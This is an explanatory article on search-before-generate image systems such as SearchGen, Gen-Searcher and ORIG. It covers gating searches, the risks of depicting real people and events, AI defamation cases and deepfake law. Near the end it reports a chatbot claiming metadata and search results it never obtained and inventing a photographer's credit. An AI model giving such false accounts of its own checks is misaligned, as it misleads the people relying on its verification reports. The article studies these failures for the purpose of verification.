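The gate lists what the generator is likely to get wrong and grades each likely error as critical, important, moderate or minimal. Only critical and important errors lead to a search. The system makes at most three queries, each for either pictures or web pages. In the researchers' examples, a poster of the Shanghai Tower triggers an image search because generators often get its spiral facade wrong, while a blue and white porcelain teapot on a marble table triggers no search.

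The filter picks the result that fills the gap with the least extra material. When one user wanted a dashboard showing the ultraviolet index in Atlanta, the filter rejected a generic widget and a skin clinic's page and kept a dashboard made for that city.

The integration step rewrites the prompt to specify what the generator should take from each reference and what it should invent. For a picture of a polar bear lost in the Sahara beside a dead acacia tree, the system had found a photograph of such a tree. The generator received this photograph along with a new prompt telling it to copy the forked branches, cracked bark and hard midday light, and to invent the bear and the dunes.

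### The cost of searching for everything

Wang and colleagues tested what happens without a gate. Their test set has 100 prompts that generators handle well unaided and 651 that need outside knowledge. They divided the 651 into prompts that benefit mainly from reference pictures and prompts that benefit mainly from text. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored each result out of 100. These are the scores for the generator Qwen-Image-2:

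| Prompts | No search | Search for everything | Selective search, better of two pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need no search | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Need pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Need text | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Searching for every prompt raised scores by 8 to 9 points on the prompts that needed a search and lowered them by about 10 points on those that didn't. Two other generators showed the same pattern, losing 7.9 and 5.5 points on the prompts that needed no search. Some of this loss may be an artefact, because the researchers chose those 100 prompts after generators did well on them. If some of the original scores were lucky, any second attempt would tend to score lower.

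The selective condition's scores are inflated because Gemini 3 Flash, after choosing what to search for, picked the better of two pictures, one made with the search results and one without. Picking the better of two raises the average even if the search contributes nothing. For example, if both scores are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the higher score is on average 10/√π, or about 5.6 points, above the mean. Qwen-Image-2 gained 5.8 points on the prompts that needed no search. Gemini 3 Flash also did the scoring, so it probably tended to pick the pictures it would score higher.

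The first two columns give a fairer estimate of how much a gate helps. A perfect gate that produced one picture per prompt would score about 70.7, 45.3 and 32.1, so it would beat always searching by 10 points on the first group and match it on the others. By the same figures, always searching beats never searching if more than about 55% of prompts need a search. That might be true of a newsroom tool, but it wouldn't be true of an app used mostly to draw dragons.

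A later experiment in the same work suggests that careless searching does more harm than searching itself. It used a smaller generator, FLUX.2 Klein 4B, and a searcher trained to follow all three steps. On prompts that needed no search, the score rose from 51.0 to 54.6. The researchers call this searcher "blind" too, because they had not yet adapted it to the generator, but unlike the searcher in the first test, it has a gate. The rewritten prompts may also account for some of the gain.

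### How references spoil a picture

Wang and colleagues describe two ways a reference can make a picture worse. One is concept corruption, in which the reference overrides something the generator would have drawn correctly. Suppose a user asks for a dragon in Van Gogh's style, and the system searches for "dragon" and retrieves a photograph of a Komodo dragon. The generator may then draw a large lizard in that style instead of a winged dragon. The gate should have prevented the search because the generator could already draw the winged dragon.

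In the copy effect, the generator takes too much from a useful reference, including its background, lighting and framing, because the patterns of colour and shape it works from do not indicate which parts the user wants. If a user wants a drawing of the mayor inspecting the flood and the reference is a photograph of her opening a bakery, the drawing may include the ribbon, the shop sign or the face of a customer who was standing beside her. The customer's face is the most serious error because it places a real person at an event they may not have attended.

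Factual fidelity requires some copying. The mayor's face should match the photograph as closely as possible, but the bakery should not come from it at all. The list of claims that must be true can therefore also serve as the list of features to copy. SearchGen's integration step is instead based on gaps in the generator's knowledge, so the generator could invent a detail that matters for the intended use.

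### The knowledge boundary

A gate needs some way to predict which searches will help. Wang and colleagues define a generator's knowledge boundary for this purpose. Let *Q*(*G*, *p*, *c*) be the quality, from 0 to 1, of the picture that generator *G* makes from prompt *p* and search results *c*. A piece of knowledge *k* is "internalizable" for that generator if, on average over the prompts that need it,

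*Q*(*G*, *p*, results of searching for *k*) − *Q*(*G*, *p*, nothing) < *ε*,

where *ε* is a small tolerance. All other knowledge is "contextual", and the system has to search for it.

In an invented example with a tolerance of 0.05, the mayor's face is contextual if photographs of her raise the quality of her portraits from 0.30 to 0.70. A dragon in Van Gogh's style is internalizable if reference pictures lower the quality of the generated images from 0.80 to 0.75.

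The definition measures only how much a search helps, so a small gain doesn't mean the generator can already depict the subject accurately. Suppose a weaker generator can't reproduce a face even from a good photograph, and a search improves its portraits of the mayor only from 0.30 to 0.32. The gain is below the tolerance, so her face counts as internalizable, like the dragon. If the router therefore skipped the search and generated a portrait, it wouldn't look like her. The router should instead show a photograph or ask a person.

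The quality score also measures more than factual accuracy. It averages up to nine components, including composition, sharpness and physical plausibility. Even for a celebrity portrait, likeness is only part of one component's rubric and part of a few other checks. On the prompts that needed outside knowledge, one FLUX.2 generator scored 16.9 for matching the reference pictures but 48.6 for physical plausibility. A search that corrected a face but spoiled the lighting could therefore barely raise the score.

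### Training the generator and the searcher together

The boundary changes when the generator changes, so Wang and colleagues train the searcher and the generator in turn. They first teach the searcher, an 8-billion-parameter model, to follow the three steps by imitating worked examples. Next, they train the generator, which makes five pictures for each prompt and its search results. A judge model scores the pictures, and training makes pictures like the best one more likely and pictures like the worst one less likely. Finally, they retrain the searcher. It makes several attempts at each prompt with the improved generator and learns only from those that score above their average, which excludes attempts where an unnecessary search spoiled the picture.

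These are the results for FLUX.2 Klein 4B:

| Generator | Searcher | Prompts needing no search | Prompts needing search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 51.0 | 24.1 |
| Trained | None | 49.9 | 25.0 |
| Original | First version | 54.6 | 26.4 |
| Trained | First version | 54.0 | 29.2 |
| Original | Retrained | 54.6 | 26.8 |
| Trained | Retrained | 56.9 | 31.8 |

The table gives little support to the researchers' claim that training moves knowledge into the generator's weights. On prompts that needed outside knowledge, training added only 0.9 points without a search, but 2.8 points with the first searcher. On the other prompts, the trained generator lost 1.1 points without a search. The generator therefore seems to have learned mainly to make better use of references.

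The table better supports the claim that a search policy should suit its generator. On the harder prompts, retraining the searcher added 2.6 points with the generator used in that training, but only 0.4 with the original generator. The final pair also scored slightly higher than the 31.2 its generator reached with Gemini 3 Flash as the searcher.

A score of 31.8 is still far too low for a newspaper. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 71.0 on the same prompts and 71.1 on those that needed no search. Wang and colleagues attribute these similar scores to a live search inside the product, but note that public documentation does not establish whether the commercial systems search. The result therefore describes the whole product, and outsiders can't determine how much of it comes from the model's weights.

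### Other agents that search first

In *Gen-Searcher*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the searcher and left the generator fixed. The searcher can look for text and pictures and open web pages many times before it writes a final prompt. Its reward depends partly on the finished picture and partly on whether the prompt contains enough correct information. The second part matters because a weak generator can spoil a picture even when the searcher has found the right facts.

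On KnowGen, a set of 630 prompts that require outside knowledge, the searcher raised Qwen-Image's score from 14.98 to 31.52 out of 100. It also raised Seedream 4.5 from 31.01 to 47.29 and Nano Banana Pro from 50.38 to 53.30, although it had trained with neither. These gains may still be consistent with the finding that a searcher should suit its generator. Every KnowGen prompt needs a search, so the test measures how well the searcher finds facts, not how well it judges when to stop. Finding the right facts probably carries over between generators more easily than deciding that a particular generator doesn't need them.

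KnowGen also has a weakness as a test of truth because its "ground truth" pictures are themselves generated. Nano Banana Pro made them from material that Gemini 3 Pro had found. People verified the samples, but a judge model compares each answer with the reference picture, so an accurate answer could lose points if the reference has the wrong number of windows.

*Unify-Agent* (2026) describes a single model that works in four steps: think, research, recaption and generate. The recaption step, which resembles SearchGen's integration step, turns the evidence into a detailed description before the model draws anything. The paper also introduces FactIP, a benchmark that tests whether pictures of rare subjects keep the right identity.

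Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation*, presented ORIG, which adds a check like the evidence gate for text. After each round of searching, a model judges whether the evidence answers its questions and either searches again or writes the prompt. The researchers tested ORIG on 514 prompts with 4,093 true-or-false questions about the finished pictures, such as whether an object has the right colour or a process the right order of steps. They also gave the generators references that people had selected, to measure how well they could draw from good evidence. The table gives the share of questions each generator passed:

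| Generator | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt, no search | ORIG | Human-selected references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 19.0% | 31.5% | 39.7% | 74.5% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 32.1% | 40.4% | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 34.6% | 41.4% | 51.4% | 81.8% |

Much of the improvement came from having GPT-5 rewrite the prompt from its own knowledge before any search. Searching added another 8 to 10 points, but more searching did not always help. With the Gemini generator, a third round in the search loop left the quality of the evidence almost unchanged and lowered accuracy from 51.4% to 50.9%. The drop is small, but Tian and colleagues plausibly suggest that extra references bring in irrelevant objects and details too fine for the generator to draw.

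The last column matters most for a fidelity router. Even with references chosen by people, the best generator failed about 18% of the questions. Each prompt has about eight questions, so if errors were independent, a picture would pass all eight only 0.818⁸ ≈ 20% of the time. Errors in one picture tend to occur together, so the true share is probably higher, and newer generators should do better. However, the right answer to every question was "true", so a judge model biased toward that answer would have overstated the generators' accuracy.

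### When to show the photograph

If a search has found the right photograph, drawing a new picture from it adds a chance of error. Let *r* be the probability that the search found the wrong photograph, and *g* the probability that the generator gets a required detail wrong when the photograph is right. If a picture based on the wrong photograph is also wrong, the two options have these error rates:

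- showing the photograph: *r*
- generating from it: 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)

Generating an image from the photograph is wrong at least as often as showing the photograph itself. With *r* = 5% and *g* = 18%, showing the photograph is wrong 5% of the time and generating from it is wrong 22.1% of the time.

However, a photograph may suit the request less well. Suppose the mayor's staff want a watercolour for her birthday card, and the disappointment of receiving a photograph instead would be a loss of 3. If an error is a loss of *L*, the expected loss is 3 + 0.05*L* for showing the photograph and 0.221*L* for generating from it, so showing the photograph is better when *L* exceeds about 17.5. A wrong face on the card was earlier given a loss of 5, so the router should generate the watercolour. For a front page, where the loss is 300, the expected loss is 18 for showing the photograph and 66.3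 for generating from it. Human review would have a loss of 8 by the earlier figures, so the best choice for the front page is to have an editor check the photograph before it runs.

This comparison applies only if a single existing picture shows everything the request requires. No photograph shows the president steering a paper boat, and a user who wants to compare the heights of two new robots may not find a photograph of them side by side. In such cases, a picture generated from separate references is reasonable if it is labelled as an illustration.

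When readers will take the picture as a record of an event and no suitable photograph can be found, the router should pass the request to a person or decline it rather than generate a substitute. For example, if the search finds only pictures of a flood three years ago, a picture generated from them would combine real shop fronts with water levels from the wrong flood, and readers could not trace it to a dated original. A photograph that seems right still needs a provenance check, which neither TIGeR's score nor SearchGen's filter provides.

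The agents that search first, SearchGen, Gen-Searcher, Unify-Agent and ORIG, all produce a new picture, and their developers score that picture. An agent that found the exact photograph an editor needed would get no credit for returning it unchanged, so it would not learn to do so from its training or testing. An operator who wants that option has to add it outside the agent, after the search finishes and before generation starts.

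## Depicting real people

A picture of a real person can show the wrong person, give the right person an inaccurate face, or show them accurately in a scene that never happened. Better generators and reference photographs make wrong faces less common, but they also make invented scenes more convincing. If a user asks for a picture of the mayor taking an envelope of cash, an unrecognisable face would do her little harm, but an accurate one could end her career.

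### When a better likeness does more harm

The earlier formula for expected loss added up the losses from separate claims. That doesn't work for the bribery picture, because the harm from the false scene depends on whether viewers recognise the mayor. Let *r* be the share of viewers who recognise her, *b* the share of those who believe the scene, and *H* the harm if every viewer did both. If harm grows in proportion to the number of people misled, it equals

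*r* × *b* × *H*.

With the invented values *b* = 0.5 and *H* = 400, the harm is 40 if a weak generator draws a mayor whom only 20% of viewers recognise, and 190 if a better generator raises recognition to 95%. For an honest portrait, the same improvement would reduce the loss.

A drawn style or a clear label lowers *b*, so the president in the paper boat does little harm even though every reader recognises the president. But some pictures do harm even when nobody believes them. In October 2025, users of Sora, OpenAI's video-generating app, made realistic clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. Few viewers can have mistaken these for real footage, since King died in 1968, but his estate still complained. Sexual images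 of a real person can also do serious harm even when labelled as fake.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

One prompt in the SearchGen benchmark asks for the celebrity Yang Chaoyue on a field ridge in rural China in the 1970s, with a long-handled hoe, earth tones and film grain. The judge model scores the result with a rubric that weights her likeness at 0.4, historically accurate clothes and surroundings at 0.4, and the colours and film grain at 0.2. A separate checklist includes whether viewers could recognise her and whether the hoe has the right form.

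Under this rubric, a picture of the wrong person could score 60 out of 100 if everything except the face were perfect. The overall score averages up to nine components, so the likeness item accounts for only about 5% of it, though a few other checks also consider the face.

Neither the rubric nor the checklist scores whether Yang agreed to the picture. The farm scene is harmless, but the same scoring would apply if the prompt put her in a police cell. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better pictures of public figures could help people produce misinformation, and they promise usage guidelines that prohibit malicious impersonation. They also note that their benchmark measures visible signs of AI generation. But it gives higher marks to pictures with fewer such signs, and the researchers trained their generator with the same scoring, which makes fake photographs harder to detect.

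Adding consent to the rubric as another weighted item wouldn't solve the problem. With a weight of 0.2, a flawless picture made without consent would still score 80. Permission has to be a condition that the router checks before it considers quality. For a real person, the router therefore needs a check in two parts:

- May the system depict this person in this way at all?
- If so, what has to be accurate?

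Permission to depict a real person depends on who they are, whether they agreed, what the picture shows them doing, how realistic it looks and where it will appear. Permission can also be conditional. For example, a router could allow a drawing of the president in a paper boat but not a realistic photograph. For accuracy, the router can use the fidelity requirement, which is a list of claims and tolerances.

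### Steps for a named person

The router can apply the check in this order:

1. Establish which person the request means, and whether they are a public figure, a private individual or a child.
2. Check permission.
3. Find reliable sources about that person.
4. Check each claim the output would make about them.
5. Generate, show a source, send the request to a reviewer or decline.

The router checks whether a depiction is permitted before searching for photographs, because collecting photographs of a private person can itself invade their privacy. It can apply some prohibitions even before identifying the person, such as a ban on all sexual images of real people.

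| Step | The mayor's portrait for a front page | The president in a paper boat |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The town and the article's date identify one officeholder | The office and the date identify one person |
| Permission | A photograph is acceptable, but the newspaper prohibits generated portraits | Acceptable as a drawing, with a caption that marks it as satire |
| Sources | The town's website and dated press photographs | The legislature's voting record, and photographs for the likeness |
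| Claims to check | Her face, her name and that she is still in office | The likeness and the rejected budget |
| Action | Show a photograph after an editor approves it | Generate from the references |

Small changes to these requests change what the router should do. If the mayor's staff want a watercolour for her birthday card, the router can generate one, because a friendly drawing for private use raises few permission concerns. If they want her ten-year-old son in it, the router should first ask whether a parent has agreed. If the cartoonist asks for a realistic photograph of the president asleep at a summit, the router should offer a drawing instead. If the legislature passed the budget after all, the paper boat still satisfies the permission check but fails the accuracy check.

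Permission from the person in a photograph is separate from permission to use the photograph. A newspaper may be free to show a mayor's face but still need a licence from the photographer.

### Finding the right person

A search can return accurate information about the wrong subject. In early 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with search results, stated that the German publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond were known for dubious business practices. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, a court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud.

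Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a long-serving court reporter whom ChatGPT presented as a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he wrote about. His name did appear beside those crimes, so a program that only checked for the name and the crime on the same page would have approved the claim. The router has to read the sentence that connects the person to the event and check who did what.

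To distinguish people who share a name, the router can add details such as the mayor's town, party and years in office, and accept a source only if it matches some of them. It shouldn't rely on the model recognizing the name, since the known-entity features described earlier can activate because a famous footballer has the same name. If two candidates remain, asking the user which one they mean is much better than publishing the wrong person's face.

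Private individuals are harder to handle because there may be no reliable source about them. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he was a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children and tried to murder his third son. The story was false, but it gave the right number and gender of his children and the right home town, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. Those details could have convinced a neighbour that the story was about him and was true. If a search finds nothing reliable about a private person, the router should decline the request, regardless of the model's confidence.

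### Checking a biography claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced a method for checking biographies claim by claim in *FActScore* (2023). A language model writes a biography, and the method splits it into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each statement against Wikipedia. A biography's score is

supported statements / all statements,

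and a model's score is the average over the biographies it agrees to write. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time, and models made more errors about people who appear less often in text. That result is too old to describe current models, many of which can search the web, but the method is still useful because it locates the false sentence. (Conformal factuality, a later technique, removes doubtful claims to meet a chosen error rate.)

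An average accuracy score can hide an error in the claim that matters most. Suppose a profile of the mayor states that she was born in the town, studied law, joined the council in 2011, took office in 2019 and has a conviction for fraud. If only the conviction is false, the profile scores 80%.

Weighting each claim by its loss corrects this. Suppose each of the four ordinary claims has a 10% chance of being false and would cause a loss of 5 if it were. Suppose also that the claim about the conviction has a 2% chance of being false but would cause a loss of 1,000. The ordinary claims then contribute 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2 to the expected loss, while the conviction claim contributes 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.

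The router can apply Chow's rule to each claim. If the penalty is 2 for leaving a claim out, 5 for a wrong birthplace and 1,000 for a wrong conviction, the router should include the birthplace only if its probability of being correct is above 1 − 2/5 = 60%, and the conviction only if it is above 1 − 2/1,000 = 99.8%. At 98%, it should leave out the conviction unless a court record or a reviewer confirms it. Leaving out an uncertain detail is easier in a written profile, where an editor can delete a sentence, than in a portrait, which has to include the face.

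Claim-level checking still depends on identifying the right person. Chiang and Lee showed in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) that models sometimes combine facts about different people with the same name into one paragraph. FActScore overrates such a paragraph because each fact is true of somebody, even though no single person fits all of them.

### What happened after false claims

Courts have given different weight to warnings that AI output may be wrong. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl used ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. According to the summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of defrauding the Second Amendment Foundation and embezzling its money. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that Walters was not a party to the case. He sued OpenAI for defamation.

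A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that ChatGPT had warned users about inaccurate output and that Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the claim. An American Enterprise Institute commentary (AEI, 2025) welcomed the ruling for encouraging developers to warn users and reduce errors, but noted that someone in Walters's position would have a better chance of winning against a newspaper that printed the claim. A newsroom therefore can't rely on the developer's warning for protection.

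The German publishers had more success. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for the false summaries and set fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of its order, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The judges rejected this because the summary could be understood on its own and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable, as Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not final.

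The two rulings are compatible, since they apply different laws to different products and readers. Riehl had reason to doubt what he read, whereas someone who looks up a company's reputation may believe the answer. In a third case, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company alleged in its complaint that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued it. The case moved to federal court, and in July 2025 the company asked to have it sent back to state court.

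In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) argues that OpenAI violated the accuracy principle in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. Ireland's regulator has since become the lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending about 20 months after filing it.

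ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen once it could search the web, according to Heise. The falsehood may still be in the model's weights, and it could return if a search gate skipped the search for his name. The gate should therefore always search when a request is about a private person. In an earlier dispute over a person's date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

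Blocking a name stops true answers as well as false ones. An operator could instead keep a record of disputed claims outside the model, linked to the identified person, and check each draft answer against it. The Munich case suggests why this would help. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first* reports that a search in February 2026 still produced a similar answer after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning.

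### What developers allow

*Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, explains that OpenAI originally let Sora users depict celebrities only if they were dead. Dead people can't consent, and the rule left their relatives to object after a video had spread. Videos could spread quickly, since the app received a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025).

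On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced a pause on Sora videos of him. OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concluded that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. It also allowed estates and authorised representatives to ask it to exclude a person, as CP24's *OpenAI’s Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) reports. Relying on requests protects people with an active estate better than those without one, and would not protect a murder victim whose relatives have never heard of Sora.

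Developers' general policies have also drawn the line in different places:

- OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.
- Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 prohibited impersonating a person, living or dead, without disclosure and in order to deceive. It allowed for exceptions such as educational, documentary and artistic uses.
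- xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 specifically prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

Under OpenAI's wording, an unlabelled realistic picture of the mayor could break the rule even if the user meant no harm. Google's wording depended on the user's intention, which a router can rarely determine from a prompt. The paper-boat cartoon would be acceptable under all three. Such policies govern what users may do with a product, so they don't describe what its filters block. A router needs conditions it can test, such as whether the picture is realistic and whether it shows the person committing a crime.

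### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses deepfakes mainly through disclosure. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under Article 50, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

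A newspaper that generates a realistic portrait of the mayor therefore has to label it, but doesn't have to label a real photograph. The paper boat is probably not a deepfake, because nobody would take it for an authentic scene. The Act also requires disclosure for AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Deepfake pictures have no such exception, so the router has to keep the label even after an editor approves the picture.

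The disclosure duty doesn't require the depicted person's consent. In June 2026, the European Parliament went further and voted for an EU-wide ban on AI for sexualised deepfakes (Kammer, 2026, *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*).

Denmark wants to add a general right to one's own likeness. Its draft law would prohibit publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, according to the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The protection would last for 50 years after death, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). The law was meant to take effect on 1 July 2026, but the government introduced the bill only in October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia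 Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year. Someone had used a picture of her to make a video without her consent, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

According to the Danish Ministry of Culture, the Danish proposal's main purpose is to give anyone a legal basis for having a platform take down an imitation, and people who share one would not face fines or prison, though they might have to pay compensation. The proposed rule concerns publication, so a picture that stays on the user's phone would not break it. The router can't predict whether the user will share a picture, so it could prompt the user about publication before making a realistic picture of a named person.

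Cyprus adopted a similar right in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. The European Commission notes that France punishes spreading AI-generated images or words of a person without their consent, unless it is obvious or stated that the content is artificial. Under a rule like that, a label or an obviously drawn style can determine whether a picture is lawful.

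In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act would not apply to the picture of the mayor taking a bribe. She would have to rely on defamation law or state laws on the use of a person's likeness.

### Satire and historical pictures

A router that refused every picture of a real person would avoid most of these problems, but it would also block political satire. Requiring consent would let politicians veto criticism of themselves. The Danish draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. American law also protects satire strongly. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988),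 the Supreme Court ruled that the preacher Jerry Falwell could not collect damages for emotional distress over a crude parody that nobody could reasonably take as fact.

The Danish draft gives historical pictures a weaker exemption than parody or criticism of power, although they may deserve one as much. A textbook illustration of a treaty signing by a prime minister who died 20 years ago is neither. If realistic enough, it could be unlawful without consent, because the protection would last for 50 years after death. King died in 1968, so it would no longer cover him. Giving families full control is also a problem when the subject did something terrible, since a dictator's children could object to an accurate picture of his crimes.

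The argument for refusal is stronger when the picture is realistic. Anybody can call a fake photograph satire, and the label may disappear when someone reposts it. A cartoonist loses little by having to use a drawing, because readers can still recognise the president and understand the joke. Some satirists lose more, such as those who imitate the look of a campaign advertisement, and a reviewer could handle their requests.

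Real photographs of historical figures often exist. The router could refuse a realistic video of Martin Luther King Jr. robbing a shop and still return an archive photograph of him for a history textbook. If a teacher wants a scene that was never photographed, the router could request a labelled drawing based on historical sources. An estate's objection would then block realistic imitations without removing King from history lessons or political cartoons.

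## Depicting real events

An old photograph can still guide a portrait of a mayor, because she looks much the same from month to month, but a flood may last only two days, and photographs of other floods show the wrong event. A generator trained before the flood has no data on it. In the first hours, when people most want pictures, a search may find only a few photographs of the flood, mixed with pictures of earlier floods, other towns and invented scenes.

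### Requests about things in the news

*Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin et al., 2026) measured how well search agents find pictures of new subjects. Its benchmark, Savanna, has 500 prompts about things that appeared in the news in July 2026. A program ran 50 standing queries, such as one for new film costumes, on each day's news. It saved each article with related reports and picked out an object with a distinctive appearance. Later searches excluded results dated more than three days after the article, to imitate the web shortly after the event.

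The researchers kept only objects that were hard to find. For each one, they retrieved eight pictures and had a model judge which ones showed the right object. Retrieval confusion is the share that did not:

κ = 1 − (correct pictures / retrieved pictures).

One article covered the outfit the fashion model Winnie Harlow wore to the 2026 World Cup. A search for her T-shirt returned six correct pictures out of eight, so κ = 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. The program rejected the T-shirt as too easy because this was below the minimum of 0.5. It then chose a face-shaped bag visible in the photographs but not mentioned in the text. Only two of eight results showed the bag, so κ = 0.75. The finished prompt puts the bag on a hotel dressing table and doesn't describe the bag's appearance.

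The search score is the share of prompts for which an agent found a usable picture of the right object. The generation score gives 80% of its weight to the object's appearance and 20% to the requested scene, so the wrong bag on a perfect dressing table still scores 20. In these results, Nano Banana Pro drew all the pictures:

| Source of the references | Search score | Generation score |
|---|---|---|
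| Nano Banana Pro's own search | not measured | 26.1 |
| Gen-Searcher | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| SCOPE, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| Ranger-8B | 67.2 | 58.9 |

The best result for any system built on a frontier model was 51.5. Ranger-8B, the researchers' own agent, has only 8 billion parameters. It learned from 15,119 worked examples that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced on news from January to June 2026.

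The researchers had removed the easy requests, so these scores don't mean that agents fail on half of ordinary ones. Ranger also trained on prompts from the same pipeline, which probably helped it. On KnowGen, the benchmark that Gen-Searcher's developers built, Ranger led Gen-Searcher by only 1.4 points. The scoring is also incomplete for a fidelity router, because it counts a missing reference as a failure, just like a wrong one, and gives an agent no credit for recognising that none of its pictures is reliable.

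### Locate, corroborate, isolate

In the first of its three steps, *locate*, Ranger reads text before it searches for images. When a prompt asked for a soft drink's 2026 bottle, it first found in the official release that the new bottle has a black cap, then searched for images. After this preparation, the first four results of its first image search included the right object 71.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% when GPT-5.1 wrote an image query directly from the prompt.

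To *corroborate*, Ranger compares each picture's content, title and source page with the facts it has found, and looks for several pictures that agree. If no picture passes these checks, or if two groups of pictures are equally plausible, it goes back to the text. On the most confusing prompts, Ranger found the right reference 56.4% of the time, compared with about 40% for the agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

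Ranger *isolates* an object by cropping it out of its surroundings, which reduces the copy effect described for SearchGen. On 102 prompts where Ranger cropped a picture, cropping raised the score for the object's appearance by 6.3 points with one generator and 3.8 with Nano Banana Pro.

The first two steps would suit the flood, provided the agreeing pictures come from different photographers or show the street from different angles. Reposts of one photograph count as a single source, as copied news reports do. Text needs the same care, because a page that a model wrote from other pages is not an independent report, even if it is accurate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026.

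Cropping a photograph of an event is riskier than cropping one of a bag. The crop could remove the street sign that shows where the photograph was taken, or make one flooded underpass look like a flooded town. If the router shows the photograph itself, it should show the whole photograph.

Savanna also leaves out the hardest cases, disasters and wars, and covers only entertainment, sports, fashion, products and culture. Disasters are harder to depict accurately because a flooded street changes by the hour, unlike the appearance of a new bag. Savanna's prompts also put real objects in invented scenes, but a picture of a flood has to show the real scene.

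Image search results for a new subject can improve over several days. Li and colleagues followed 50 new subjects from their first announcement and searched for each at fixed times. The first eight results included a correct picture 68% of the time within a day, 76% on day three and 80% on day seven. Residents with phones probably post flood pictures sooner than that, but confirming where and when a picture was taken still takes time. A router that finds no reliable picture should therefore offer to search again later.

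### True photographs in the wrong place

A genuine photograph with a false caption is hard to detect by looking at it, because nothing in the picture is fake. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists. The center asked whether each photograph was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, had the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, got all three right just over a quarter of the time.

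One photograph showed the October 2024 flood in Valencia, Spain. Perplexity identified the flood from a number plate, the buildings and the muddy water. Grok used similar clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

Many of these errors arose because most of the chatbots described the photograph in words and then searched for the description. One chatbot described a photograph of a house in Morocco after an earthquake as a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling, which also fits a kitchen in Kharkiv after Russian shelling, and it reported the wrong disaster. A reverse image search compares colours, shapes and textures instead, and it found the Valencia photograph, with its credit, in news articles.

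Every chatbot also rejected real evidence at least once. GPT-5 classified a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated, on the grounds that a thorough search had found no copy in reputable outlets. For a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake, Copilot listed metadata and search results it had never obtained, then credited the picture to a "John Smith" in Moscow. A router should therefore run the reverse image search itself and keep the log, since a model's account of its checks may be false.

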